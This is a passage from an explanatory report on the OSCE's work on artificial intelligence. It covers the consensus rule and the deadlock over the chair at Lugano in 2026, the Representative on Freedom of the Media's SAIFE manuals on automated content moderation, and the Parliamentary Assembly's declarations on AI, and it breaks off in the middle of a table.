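# The OSCE's work on artificial intelligence: free expression, parliamentary declarations and military confidence-building

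## How the OSCE makes decisions and what authority its AI documents have

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is an intergovernmental body whose 57 member countries, called participating States, include the United States and Canada. It began as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a Cold War forum for talks between East and West that produced the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. It took its present name in 1995 and is based in Vienna. Euronews' *OSCE summit convenes to elect new presidency amid improbable unanimity* (2026) describes it as the world's largest regional security organisation and one of the few that include Russia, Ukraine and Ukraine's Western allies.

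Since about 2019, several parts of the OSCE have published guidance, passed declarations and held discussions on artificial intelligence. Nearly all of what they have produced is advice. A search found no text on AI that all 57 participating governments have agreed to.

### Comprehensive security and the bodies that work on AI

The OSCE was founded on the idea that how a country treats its own people and how its economy is doing affect its neighbours' security as much as its armed forces do. Diplomats call this comprehensive security and divide the work into three "dimensions": politico-military, economic and environmental, and human, which covers human rights, democracy and the media. Governments still use this idea in their arguments. Estonia and seven other States criticised Georgia's treatment of protesters and journalists in the OSCE's *Thirty-Second Meeting of the Ministerial Council*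 (2025), the collected papers of the foreign ministers' meeting in Vienna that December. They cited a 1991 agreement that human rights commitments are the legitimate concern of every participating State and not only an internal affair.

AI touches all three dimensions, so no single OSCE body is responsible for it. The Representative on Freedom of the Media monitors media freedom in all participating States and warns of violations. Since 2019, the office has run a project called "Spotlight on AI and Freedom of Expression" (SAIFE), which produced a policy manual. The Parliamentary Assembly (OSCE PA), made up of national legislators, has addressed AI in texts such as The Hague Declaration. Its Special Representative on AI, Federica Onori, went to Vienna to discuss AI-driven disinformation and the possible use of AI in mediation, according to the OSCE PA. The Forum for Security Co-operation is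 the Vienna body where States discuss military matters. In 2025, with Spain in the chair, it discussed the responsible military use of new technologies.

The country that holds the Chairpersonship leads the OSCE for a year and sets its agenda. Switzerland, which holds it in 2026, made "anticipating technologies for a safe and humane future" one of its five priorities, and the year's programme included a technology conference in Geneva. The Secretariat's permanent staff support the chair and the Forum.

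Military work on AI uses the OSCE term "confidence- and security-building measure" (CSBM). A CSBM is a step that States agree to take so that others can better understand their armed forces, such as exchanging data on troops and equipment or announcing an exercise before it starts. A neighbour that knows about an exercise in advance is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The OSCE's main set of CSBMs is the Vienna Document, which States last revised in 2011.

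### The consensus rule, and what happened at Lugano

Governments take OSCE decisions in four bodies: summits of national leaders, the Ministerial Council of foreign ministers, the Permanent Council of ambassadors in Vienna, which runs daily business, and the Forum for Security Co-operation. All four work by consensus, which the *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) define as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State". A decision therefore needs no votes in favour, but any one State can block it by objecting. Absence does not count as an objection. *Decision-making in the OSCE* (Liechtenstein, 2013) traces the principle to the preparatory talks of 1973, before the organisation existed.

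The consensus rule makes it hard for the OSCE to reach decisions. At the 2020 ministerial meeting in Tirana, diplomats considered 20 draft decisions and declarations, and by SHR Monitor's count four won consensus. Finland, which chaired the OSCE in 2025, won support for that year's budget from every State but one, so the budget was not adopted. Its foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, told colleagues that in the OSCE it takes "57 to tango". Russia also used the rule in 2025 to block one of the Forum's planned discussions, which the chair then had to hold as a side event.

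There is still a serious case for the consensus rule. SHR Monitor's *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022) argues that consensus ties every State to all OSCE commitments, because each had the chance to object and did not. A government under criticism cannot claim that others outvoted it. This argument applies well to existing commitments, such as those on media freedom, but much less to a new subject like AI, where there are no commitments yet to hold anyone to. Governments can also still reach consensus on some decisions. Friesendorf and Kartsonaki, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, point out that in late 2024 governments agreed on a new Secretary General and new heads for all three of the OSCE's autonomous institutions.

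When the Ministerial Council met in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026, States had still not agreed on a chair for 2027, although under the Rules they should normally choose each year's chair two years ahead. The European Union had backed Cyprus a year earlier, but by the Lugano meeting the countries under consideration were Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway, as La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l'OSCE* (2026) reported. On 20 November, Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis had tried to break the deadlock by proposing a package of chairs for 2027 to 2029 (OSCE, 2026). A package gives a State that dislikes one chair a reason to accept it in order to get another.

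The attempt to agree on the OSCE's future chairmanship failed. According to Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, the Swiss government had counted "a large majority" of States in favour, but the decision required consensus. The American and Russian foreign ministers stayed away. None of the four candidates had everyone's support, Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026) noted. In one public dispute, some Western States question Azerbaijan's bid on human rights grounds, and Azerbaijan calls that interference, as 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *欧安组织轮值主席国难产 各方分歧难解*.

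If the States don't agree on a chair by 31 December, the OSCE will be in a situation it has never faced. Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary who closed the meeting, said it would lose the Permanent Council, committee meetings, decisions, special representatives and dialogue. Most of that follows from the Rules, since the chairing country presides over the Permanent Council and puts draft decisions to it. Field missions also need the Council's decisions to continue. The OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2025) records that the Council extended the mission in Albania on 30 December 2025. The OSCE (2026) announced on 27 November that States had adopted the 2027 budget, so staff could keep their jobs even with nobody to convene their governments.

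The AI work would probably suffer unevenly. On paper, three parts of the OSCE could carry on. The Representative on Freedom of the Media has a standing mandate, and the Parliamentary Assembly makes its own rules. The Forum for Security Co-operation does not depend on the annual chair, because its own chair passes from State to State three times a year in French alphabetical order. Fasel's phrase "no dialogue" implies a wider loss, but he was pressing 57 delegations to move. The Permanent Council would certainly be lost, and it is the body best placed to turn advice on AI into a commitment between ministerial meetings.

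As of 6 December, the OSCE had still not chosen a country to succeed Switzerland as chair. *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swissinfo report that consultations would continue in Vienna the following week. Ministers can decide between meetings and have done so over the holidays before. On 24 December 2025, almost three weeks after the Vienna meeting closed, they set the date and place of the Lugano meeting.

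### Five kinds of text

A reader who looks up "OSCE" and "AI" will find documents of very different weight under the same logo. From the most authority to the least:

| Text | Who has to agree to it | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Decision or declaration of a decision-making body | All 57 participating States | Politically binding, or a record of views they share |
| Chair's summary | The chair | One account of a discussion |
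| Parliamentary Assembly declaration | National legislators, under the Assembly's own rules | Advice to governments |
| Policy manual from an OSCE office | The office | Expert guidance |
| Outside expert's paper | Its authors | An argument |

The only firm distinction is between the first row and the other four. The Rules reserve the name "OSCE document" for texts that a decision-making body has adopted by consensus, and they expressly exclude anything that a chair or an OSCE office issues alone. The order of the other four rows is a judgement and depends on the use. A chair's summary is the better source for finding out what governments said in a meeting, but a manual is more useful to someone drafting a media law.

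Even the documents in the top row are only "politically binding", which means that governments have made a commitment to each other that no court will enforce. In the exchange of military data, for example, the Forum's chair reported for 2025 that some States were still sending no information, or were withholding it from some of the others. States can also attach their own interpretation to a decision they join. The OSCE's *Journal of the 1559th Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2026) records that Türkiye and Russia each attached an interpretative statement to a decision about a conference agenda. If an agenda drew two such statements, a decision on AI would surely draw more, and anyone citing it would need to read them.

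The manuals are the documents most likely to cause confusion. The web page for the OSCE's *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (2021), the SAIFE manual, names the Representative on Freedom of the Media as the source and the OSCE as the publisher. A disclaimer below says the views in the document are not "necessarily endorsed by" the OSCE unless it is explicitly named as the author. It is therefore accurate to write "the Representative's manual recommends", but not "the OSCE requires platforms to". News coverage often misses this distinction. For example, the Digital Watch headline *OSCE warns AI threatens freedom of thought* credits the whole organisation with a publication in the field of its human rights office, which also works on AI.

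Readers can also mistake parliamentary texts for government commitments, because legislators write in the style of diplomats. In a 2024 resolution on AI and terrorism, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly said it was "deeply concerned" about terrorists' use of AI and about deepfakes that radicalise people. Ministers did not adopt that wording and are not bound by it.

Advice can still rest on the media freedom commitments that governments have accepted in the Helsinki Final Act, the later Copenhagen Document and a 2018 ministerial decision on the safety of journalists. When a manual or a declaration applies one of these commitments to AI, the commitment still counts, whatever the status of the new text. It helps to cite the commitment as binding and its application to AI as the office's or the Assembly's own interpretation.

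### The search for an AI text that all 57 States have agreed

The official record of the 2025 ministerial meeting contains only two ministerial decisions, and ministers took neither of them at the meeting itself. One, of 1 September 2025, closed the structures that had dealt with the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and the other, of 24 December, set the time and place of the Lugano meeting. The OSCE's (2025) list of results also includes a "Final Document", which is a bound volume of papers, including speeches and statements by groups of States, rather than a joint declaration. A sentence in that volume may have the support of all 57 governments or of only one.

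It is less certain whether the Lugano meeting produced an agreement on AI. Press reports of the meeting are about the missing chair and mention no such agreement. An official who needs to be sure can check the list of adopted texts on the OSCE's page for the meeting. The Permanent Council may also have referred to AI in passing in one of its decisions, which numbered more than 1,500 by 2026.

The closest match the search found is a decision from Tirana, the OSCE's *Preventing and Combating Corruption through Digitalization and Increased Transparency* (2020), which does not mention AI. Ministers call on States to move paper systems online, above all in public procurement, to use digital tools that make public services more accountable, and to provide safe reporting channels for whistle-blowers. A government that buys software to flag suspicious contracts could fairly cite the decision in support.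 However, the decision gives no guidance on false accusations that result from the software or on a bidder's right to an explanation, only a general reminder to uphold the rule of law and human rights.

Ministers who agree on only two texts in a year, one of which just sets the date and place of a meeting, are failing to agree on most subjects. The gap is therefore not evidence that they decided against dealing with AI.

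### Four questions for any OSCE text on AI

1. Who issued it? The reference code usually gives this away. "MC.DEC" and "PC.DEC" mark decisions of the Ministerial and Permanent Councils, and "DEL" marks a statement by a delegation or the chair. Reports and letters, such as the Secretary General's, carry "GAL". A manual or an expert's paper may have no such code, and then the author's name and any disclaimer have to do.

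2. Which States agreed to it? For a decision the answer is all 57, subject to any interpretative statements at the end. A joint statement lists its supporters at the top. For a manual the answer is none.

3. What exactly does it ask? The verbs matter, and so do the escape clauses. The Tirana decision "calls upon" States to act, "encourages" them to use the OSCE for sharing experience, and "tasks" OSCE offices with helping those that request it. Many of its points apply only "where appropriate" or "in accordance with domestic law", which leaves a reluctant government plenty of room.

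4. Who checks? The Tirana decision gives nobody the job of monitoring what States do. CSBMs are different: the Secretariat's Conflict Prevention Centre issues monthly and quarterly reports on how States carry them out. A text on AI with no equivalent depends on other governments, journalists or the Representative on Freedom of the Media to notice when a State ignores it.

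## Protecting free expression when AI selects and removes online content

Large online platforms use software to moderate and curate content, which editors used to do. Moderation means finding material that breaks a law or a platform's rules and then removing, blocking or demoting it. Curation means choosing and ranking what each user sees, for example in a news feed. Human staff alone could not do either at the scale of these platforms. Facebook removed more than 20 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2020, according to the OSCE's SAIFE manual. The Representative on Freedom of the Media started SAIFE because the same software also removes or demotes lawful speech, usually with no explanation.

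### How the software works and how it restricts speech

The OSCE's 2020 paper on AI and free expression, which Barbora Bukovska drafted, describes three stages at which a post can be moderated. Before publication, an upload filter blocks material that matches an unwanted category. After publication, ranking software determines which users see the post and for how long. If someone reports the post, human moderators, software or both review it, and they may delete it or suspend the account.

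Filters for images and video rely on hashes, which are numbers that an algorithm computes from a file to serve as its fingerprint. With a simple hash, changing a single pixel produces a different number, so the filter is easy to evade. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA for child abuse images, still match after someone edits the picture. Within hours of the 2019 Christchurch attack, Facebook added hashes of about 800 versions of the gunman's video to a database it shared with Google, Twitter and Microsoft. For text, people label example posts as "offensive" or "not offensive", and a model learns to predict the label for new ones.

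Both methods cause wrongful removals. A hash match shows that two clips are the same, but not whether the person posting is celebrating a killing, reporting on it or preserving evidence. A text classifier reproduces the judgements of the people who labelled its examples, and the same word can mean different things from different speakers. "Queer" can be a slur or a word that gay people use about themselves, so a filter against homophobia can remove gay users' own posts.

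The SAIFE manual states without qualification that automated systems cannot judge context. The studies it cites are from 2019 to 2021, and large language models now read context much better than the classifiers of that time, which changes what the tools are useful for. In *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) sees the most promise in using language models to help human moderators, explain decisions and speed up appeals. It still considers them a serious threat to civic freedoms when platforms use them as blunt tools for removing content.

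Demotion is harder to notice than removal because the platform leaves the post up but shows it to few people or nobody, a practice known as shadowbanning. An editor who sees readership fall may simply conclude that the story didn't interest readers. In 2024 the Representative's office held a workshop in Sarajevo on the subject. Radsch reports from it in *Workshop on Big Tech and Media Freedom* that platforms rarely tell news outlets why they demoted or blocked something or how to appeal.

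Ranking can restrict speech even when nobody has broken a rule. Platforms earn money from advertising, so they rank posts to keep people on the site. Bukovska's paper for the OSCE argues that this favours sensational material. Each news story competes on its own against every other post, which rewards clickbait. A careful report on a town's budget can stay online but reach almost nobody. The paper accepts that platforms have to rank posts somehow, since no user could read everything, but objects that companies choose the criteria for profit and keep them secret.

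Profiling can stop people from speaking. Companies build profiles of users from small digital traces and data on supposedly similar people, and these profiles can include political beliefs or sexual orientation. People who suspect that a company or the police can see this information may keep their opinions to themselves. This effect is the hardest of the four to measure because unwritten posts leave no record.

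### From the 2020 paper to the 2022 manual

Harlem Désir, then the Representative, published Bukovska's paper in July 2020. It criticised the lack of transparency, independent oversight and effective remedies when AI restricts speech. It also objected that public authorities were bypassing the courts by pressing companies to remove material. The pandemic had just pushed governments and platforms to rely more on automation.

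The OSCE then ran a public consultation with 38 open questions until October 2020. Two American research groups, New America's Open Technology Institute and Ranking Digital Rights, sent a joint reply, *OSCE AI Free Expression Consultation Questions*, which put overbroad censorship and discriminatory outcomes first among their concerns. In early 2021 the office and Access Now, a digital rights group, held four expert workshops to draft recommendations. The resulting manual is dated 2021, but Désir's successor, Teresa Ribeiro, presented it on 26 January 2022, according to the OSCE's *Safeguarding freedom of expression in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022). More than 120 experts contributed, according to the OSCE's *Launch of the SAIFE Policy Manual*.

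Three of the manual's four areas match the case studies in the 2020 paper. The fourth changed from surveillance by States to advertising that depends on tracking people, which the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff calls "surveillance capitalism". The two subjects are closely related, since States that watch whole populations mostly use data that companies have collected.

The manual is expert guidance and is not binding. Nearly all its recommendations are addressed to States, which should then impose duties on platforms by law. The right-hand column below therefore lists what platforms would have to do if a State followed the advice.

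| Area | States should | Platforms would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Security threats | Define illegal content clearly; not require automated detection; publish every removal request they send | Disclose which tools they use on which kind of illegal content; give reasons for removals; offer human review |
| Hate speech | Give equality bodies the powers and money to challenge discriminatory moderation, including in court | Publish how many moderators work in each region and language; keep removed posts for researchers; consult the groups affected |
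| Media pluralism | Support a diverse media landscape; act against monopolies | Explain how they rank content; give users control over it |
| Surveillance capitalism | Set limits on tracking-based advertising; not exploit companies' data for their own surveillance | Seek consent before collecting data for profiling; let users see, correct and delete their profiles |

Two duties apply in every area. Platforms should carry out human rights impact assessments, with the affected groups taking part, to study whom a system could harm before launch and throughout its use. They should also let independent auditors examine their systems, including error rates and training data. Without audits, the other duties would be hard to enforce, because only the company would know whether its explanations were true.

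The SAIFE manual is least convincing where it recommends that users be able to opt out of automated moderation, or ideally have to opt in. This makes sense for the content a person sees but much less for the content they post, because spammers and harassers would be the first to opt out. The manual adds that platforms should then find other ways to keep users safe, but on a site with millions of posts a day, that would mostly mean hiring more staff.

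### A worked example: the one-hour filter

A hypothetical bill, proposed by a government after a terrorist attack, would require every large platform to run software that checks all posts and removes "extremist" ones within an hour of upload. Platforms would pay a fine for each post they miss. The bill has no provisions for telling users or for appeals. It would have to change in six places to follow the SAIFE manual.

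1. The duty to filter has to go. States should refrain from legally requiring automated tools that detect illegal or harmful content, and no rewording gets around that. Platforms could still filter by choice, and large ones already do. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, reports that companies' own tools find the vast majority of terrorist content, with few removals starting from a police or government request.

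2. A defined offence has to replace "extremist". Child sexual abuse material is illegal whatever the context. Incitement to terrorism is illegal mainly because of the speaker's intent and the risk that someone will act on it, and software is poorly placed to judge either. The new clause would refer to incitement as the criminal code defines it, and independent courts would explain where the line runs.

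3. The hour has to start later. If it runs from upload, no human has time to look, and the deadline forces platforms to filter even after the first clause has gone. It could run from an order by a court or an independent authority about a particular post. The EU's regulation on terrorist content has a one-hour limit of this kind, which starts when the platform receives a removal order.

4. The fines have to cover both kinds of mistake. A platform that pays only for posts it misses will delete anything doubtful. Platforms should assess how often they remove lawful posts as well as how often they miss illegal ones, so the law could penalise a failure to measure and correct either.

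5. Users need notice and a way to appeal. The platform would tell the author which rule the post broke, have a person review the decision on request, and restore the post if it was wrong. The author could still go to court. The platform would also have to keep the removed material, since a deleted video may be evidence of a crime.

6. The government has to show that the law is worth its cost to free speech. That means publishing its own requests to platforms, assessing the effect on human rights beforehand, and proving that automated tools find illegal posts that other methods would miss.

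Another example with invented numbers shows why the last point matters. If users upload 10 million posts a day and 1,000 of them are illegal, a filter that catches 95% of the illegal posts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the lawful ones would remove 950 illegal posts and about 50,000 lawful ones. The filter would classify about 99.5% of all posts correctly, but about 98 of every 100 posts it removed would be lawful.

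The interior ministry would have a good objection to all this, because the redrafted bill is slower and a video of an attack can spread to millions of people while a judge is still reading the file. The manual relies on voluntary filtering to cover that delay, but it also criticises the companies' shared database of terrorist material as secretive and beyond public scrutiny. The fifth change should therefore also cover posts that platforms remove on their own initiative. Otherwise the safeguards would protect only the few people whose posts were subject to an official order.

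### What SAIFE Renewed added

The 2022 manual came out before ChatGPT. In 2024 the Representative's office began a second phase, SAIFE Renewed, to put the earlier safeguards into practice and address newer problems. OSCE's *Healthy Online Information Spaces and Artificial Intelligence* lists generative AI, the relationship between news media and large technology companies, digital surveillance and information operations among its subjects. The work built on David Kaye's report on AI's effect on media pluralism, which came out of a 2023 workshop.

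The main concern of the new phase is that news outlets depend on a few companies to reach much of their audience, and those companies also compete with them for advertising. Radsch notes that Google has more than 90% of the search market in most countries, so a change in its rankings can determine whether an outlet succeeds or fails. Generative AI makes this worse because developers train models on journalism without asking or paying, and because chatbot summaries give readers less reason to visit the outlet's site. Investigative reporting suffers most, since it is expensive to produce but easy to summarise.

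Four officials who monitor free expression for international organisations issued the OSCE's *Joint statement on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (2025) in Brussels on 7 May 2025. They were Irene Khan for the United Nations, Jan Braathu for the OSCE, Pedro Vaca for the Organization of American States and Geereesha Topsy Sonoo for the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The statement consists mostly of separate remarks by the four. Vaca called on developers to build free expression into AI from the earliest stages. Braathu objected to the unpaid use of journalism to train AI and proposed public information spaces that prioritise public interest information. Sonoo warned that AI developed outside Africa works badly in African languages and would deepen inequality. Khan wanted AI judged by whether it restores public trust in information.

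On 24 October, the same four offices adopted OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which sets out detailed demands. It calls on states to make human rights checks a condition of buying AI from companies, to base the use of data for AI training on consent and compensation, and not to use AI surveillance to silence journalists. Any restriction states adopt against AI-made falsehoods must leave room for satire and political commentary. OSCE parliamentarians have also taken up the issue of such falsehoods.

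Two days earlier, Braathu's office and the Forum on Information and Democracy had launched a second manual, *Safeguarding Media Freedom in the Age of Big Tech Platforms and AI*, by Schiffrin, Kostic and colleagues (2025). Its three aims are visibility, viability and vigilance.

Visibility means people can find journalism online. States should first require platforms to disclose how they rank news and to let users choose a ranking system from another provider. Stronger measures include requiring platforms to place journalism higher in the feed and forbidding them to drop news ("must-carry" rules). Generative AI products should link to the original reporting.

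Bargaining codes can help keep news outlets financially viable. These laws make large platforms negotiate with publishers, who often act as a group, over payment for news. Australia's code led to payments from Google and Meta, and Radsch cites evidence that outlets there hired more journalists and that smaller ones benefited too. But a platform can avoid paying by dropping news, as Meta did in Canada. Meta also declined to renew its Australian deals, and Australia has since proposed a levy on platforms that refuse to negotiate. Schiffrin and colleagues recommend a similar digital levy, with the revenue reserved for independent public interest media and distributed by independent bodies. A platform that owes a levy whether or not it carries news gains nothing by dropping it, which is a clear advantage over a code.

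The manual uses the word "vigilance" for the safety of journalists online. It recommends that platforms build in protection from the start, for example with a safety mode for journalists under attack, and have independent auditors check the design. It also recommends that states set up a fund for targeted journalists and avoid criminal laws that officials could use against critics.

### The risk of helping governments that repress the media

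The 2022 manual mainly recommends that States require platforms to explain their decisions, assess the harm they may do, hear appeals and allow audits. It also warns that demoting harmful posts can end up promoting mainstream news at the expense of marginalised voices. The 2025 manual recommends that governments consider requiring platforms to promote journalism. Someone must then decide what counts as public-interest journalism. A government that controls that decision could put state television at the top of every feed, spend the levy on loyal newspapers and cite the OSCE manual as justification.

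Schiffrin and colleagues call this the "paradox of privilege" and propose several safeguards. Journalists' own self-regulatory bodies should decide who qualifies, through an open process that a wide range of outlets can enter. An authority independent of the government should enforce the rules. Platforms should publish who benefits and how. Measures that interfere more must have stronger safeguards, and States should consider the strongest measures only where the rule of law and public institutions are strong.

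That last condition is the weak point, because each government judges for itself whether it meets it. The governments most likely to abuse a must-carry rule are also the least likely to admit that their courts are not independent. The Representative can criticise them afterwards but has no power to grant or withdraw permission. The manual's ordering of its measures offers better protection. Letting users choose their own ranking system and publishing the criteria both give a repressive ministry very little to abuse. An adviser in a country with a captured regulator can recommend these two measures and leave out prominence rules and levies.

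Inaction also does harm. Radsch argues that recent events show media freedom requires more than reduced State intervention, because companies have themselves blocked news in Canada and elsewhere. Governments intent on controlling the press can do so without the 2025 recommendations. The case for the recommendations is strongest in countries where institutions work but newspapers are going bankrupt.

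Platforms have objected mostly by playing down the economic value of news, lobbying against payment laws and, as in Canada, withdrawing. Other critics say that bargaining codes favour large publishers, and the Australian evidence only partly rebuts this. *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’*, a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, quotes Khan accusing the United States of using tariffs and sanctions to dissuade other countries from regulating its platforms and AI companies. The threat of such measures may influence a small participating State more than anything in either manual.

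### Signs of use

Most of the evidence on how people have used the manuals comes from events and publicity. The European Federation of Journalists' *OSCE toolkit on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* promoted the first phase's online resources. At the launch of the second manual in Vienna, a representative of the British regulator Ofcom suggested that each State implement at least one recommendation. In a survey afterwards, 40% of respondents said they were very likely to apply what they had learned in their daily work, and 86% wanted support for regional and national follow-up, according to the OSCE's *Healthy Online Information Spaces Conference Report* (2026). The respondents had chosen to attend and were describing their intentions. POINT's *Safeguarding media freedom in the age of big tech and AI* (2026) reports that a panel of media specialists from the Western Balkans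 discussed the manual with a member of the Representative's office in June 2026.

Governments are legislating on these subjects, but often follow a model other than the 2022 manual. According to the OSCE conference report, draft platform laws in the Western Balkans mainly aim to implement the EU's Digital Services Act, because countries there want to join the EU. The Act and the manual both cover transparency, appeals and audits, so a new law that contains all three is weak evidence of the manual's influence. Stronger evidence would be a clause that goes further than the Act, such as opt-in by default for automated moderation, or an explanatory note that cites the manual.

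## What the Parliamentary Assembly asks governments to do about AI

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly covers a wider range of AI issues than the Representative on Freedom of the Media, who works on speech. Since 2023 it has made non-binding requests to governments about AI in weapons, elections, counter-terrorism, hospitals and workplaces, and about the data that companies use to train it. Its fullest texts on AI date from July 2026, when it met in The Hague.

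### From committee draft to declaration

The Assembly holds its annual session in early summer. Three general committees each prepare a draft resolution: one on political affairs and security, one on economics, science, technology and the environment, and one on democracy and human rights. Members propose amendments and vote, first in committee and then in the full Assembly, as *Ukraine, AI, and Energy Security in Spotlight* describes for the 2023 session. The three resolutions become the chapters of the declaration, and separate resolutions on single subjects, known as supplementary items, accompany them. Members passed 16 of these items in 2024, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Bucharest Declaration adopted with calls by parliamentarians for co-operation*.

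The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly passes texts by majority vote, so no delegation has a veto. *The Hague Declaration and Resolutions* (2026) almost certainly could not have passed if delegations had one. In it, members demand that Russia withdraw from all of Ukraine and urge Georgia to investigate allegations of torture. They also complain of the "continued misuse of the consensus rule", which has kept governments from holding a major human rights meeting since 2021.

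Majority voting lets the Assembly adopt bolder texts but gives those texts less influence over governments. About 225 parliamentarians from 55 States attended the Bucharest session, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (2024), but a minister can still object that the government had no vote.

Each chapter begins with a long list of concerns, introduced by words such as "recognizing" or "alarmed by". The requests come only after the line "The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly:", so an official who wants to cite what legislators asked for should quote from that part.

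### The texts before The Hague

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Luxembourg Declaration and Resolutions* (2019) appeared in the year the SAIFE project began, but when members summarised their record on AI in 2026, they started with the *Vancouver Declaration and Resolutions* (2023). According to that summary, the Assembly wanted parliamentarians to be trained in coding and AI so that they could better oversee governments on cyberthreats and the military use of new technology.

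The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a conference that the Portuguese parliament hosted in Lisbon on 20 May 2024. About 170 people attended, including 70 legislators from 27 States. Participants discussed the use of weaponised drone swarms by terrorists and China's export of AI surveillance systems. They also heard that software can detect abnormal bidding for public contracts, but that corrupt officials can feed it biased data. The experts agreed that a global agreement on AI was unrealistic for now and that regional blocs such as the EU should lead. The proposals included labels on AI-generated content, a right to appeal automated decisions to a human, and a sub-committee of the Assembly to follow AI.

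Six weeks later, in Bucharest, the Assembly asked governments for labels too. Drafts for Bucharest already existed when the Lisbon conference met, so it is hard to tell how much the conference contributed. The idea of a dedicated body on AI has lasted longest, and the Assembly has returned to it every year since.

According to the Assembly's later summary, the main Bucharest text covered disinformation, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and discriminatory profiling. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and the Fight Against Terrorism* (2024), a supplementary item from the same session, gives lawmakers more specific proposals. Members encouraged States to make it a crime to develop, distribute or use AI for terrorist purposes, including propaganda, recruitment and financing. They called for independent regulators that monitor AI according to risk, and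 for mandatory labels on all AI-generated or manipulated content. They also wanted more research into AI that detects terrorist activity, with human rights safeguards.

Governments would have to narrow two of these requests before legislating on them. The same model may draft both a terrorist recruitment leaflet and a school newsletter, so a crime of "developing" AI for terrorism would have to depend on the developer's intent. The labelling request, read literally, covers a holiday photo that a phone has brightened. The resolution also twice presents the EU's AI Act as the standard to follow, which is awkward for an organisation of 57 States, 30 of them outside the EU.

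The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Porto Declaration and Resolutions* (2025) treats AI mostly as an economic matter. Members asked for retraining of workers, more energy-efficient algorithms, and rules that protect privacy and reduce algorithmic bias while leaving room for innovation. They also wanted governments to get better at detecting foreign manipulation by bots and deepfakes. The chapter on political affairs and security does not mention AI.

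### The Hague Declaration: AI in all three chapters

A year later, the security chapter had several paragraphs on AI. In paragraph 26, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly expresses concern about AI as a "force multiplier" in hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war, such as hacking, sabotage and disinformation. Members had in mind automated cyberoperations, interference in elections and the new weak points that AI creates in critical infrastructure.

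In paragraph 45, on counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, members ask States to prevent the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, missiles, drones and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. The request concerns proliferation "in violation of international obligations", so it does not call for a ban, and a State that develops such weapons for its own forces could vote for it.

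In paragraph 46, the Assembly asks States to keep military AI within international law, including the law of armed conflict, and to hold people accountable through "a responsible human chain of command and control". It also asks them to provide for legal review, training, rigorous testing, and safeguards against civilian harm, bias, failure and misuse. The wording on command is weaker than it may look, because an officer who releases a drone swarm for a whole night could be answerable for the system without approving a single strike. Legal review is the firmest item, because States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already have to review new weapons. The Assembly also wants confidence-building measures for AI, a subject for the OSCE's military forum.

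In the second chapter, members worry that a few countries and corporations hold the key AI capabilities and the semiconductors and rare earths they depend on. They ask for risk-based rules with "meaningful human oversight", particularly in health, education, employment, public administration and elections. They encourage businesses to disclose how much energy and water large data centres use, and urge parliaments to protect minors from the harms of AI.

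The Assembly's most ambitious request, in paragraph 123, encourages States to explore an international instrument with "enforceable red lines" for advanced AI. This goes some way beyond the view of experts in Lisbon, who thought a global agreement was out of reach. But the Assembly doesn't name any red lines, and a government could meet the request to "explore options" just by attending one meeting.

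Paragraph 210, in the third chapter, is the most open to abuse. In it, members call for laws "to prevent and counter the spread of disinformation", including content that AI generates or amplifies. The paragraph makes no exception for satire or political commentary, although the international free-expression officials had insisted on one nine months earlier. A government that wants to silence critics could quote it in the preamble to a bill. The best response would be to cite the same chapter, where the previous paragraph urges States to repeal laws that infringe on journalists' work and members elsewhere stress the need to protect freedom of expression.

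### The separate resolution on AI governance

At its Hague session, the Assembly also passed a supplementary item devoted to AI, with 16 requests. At least three of them repeat requests made in Porto, and the one on foreign manipulation does so almost word for word. The new requests are more useful than the repeated ones.

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's most specific request is that national human rights institutions oversee the effects of AI on human rights, with access to documents held by public authorities and private companies. These institutions, such as ombudsmen and human rights commissions, are public but independent, and the United Nations' Paris Principles set the standard for their independence. If older customers complained that a bank's software kept refusing them loans, an ombudsman with this access could demand the bank's test results by age group instead of relying on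 the bank's own account. But the Assembly asks States to guarantee only "appropriate" access "in accordance with national legislation", so a government whose law gives no access could claim to comply already.

On generative AI, members ask States to regulate the sources of training data, set up consent procedures, ensure that AI-generated content is identifiable, and deal with complaints from people whose personal data or creative work developers have used. They do not ask for payment, although the free-expression officials had asked for compensation as well as consent. They also leave open the harder problem of what should happen to models that developers have already trained without consent.

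The Assembly's requests on work and health care are more general. It asks policymakers to anticipate how AI will affect jobs, support retraining, and make AI-driven workplace decisions transparent and accountable. In health care, it asks States to regulate AI to protect patients' privacy, prevent the misuse of surveillance and make clear who owns the data, while using AI to improve diagnosis and treatment. It also asks that AI-enabled services suit older people and keep a human in the process.

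### Which requests a government could be checked against

A reader can sort these requests with a simple test. A request is checkable if it is possible to name the law or document that would exist if the government had complied, and to describe a government that had plainly failed. Here are two that pass and two that do not:

| Request | Evidence to look for | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| Give human rights institutions access to companies' AI documents (The Hague, 2026) | A legal power to demand the documents, and a penalty for refusing | Yes |
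| Make labels on AI-generated content mandatory (Bucharest, 2024) | A labelling law in force, and an authority that enforces it | Yes |
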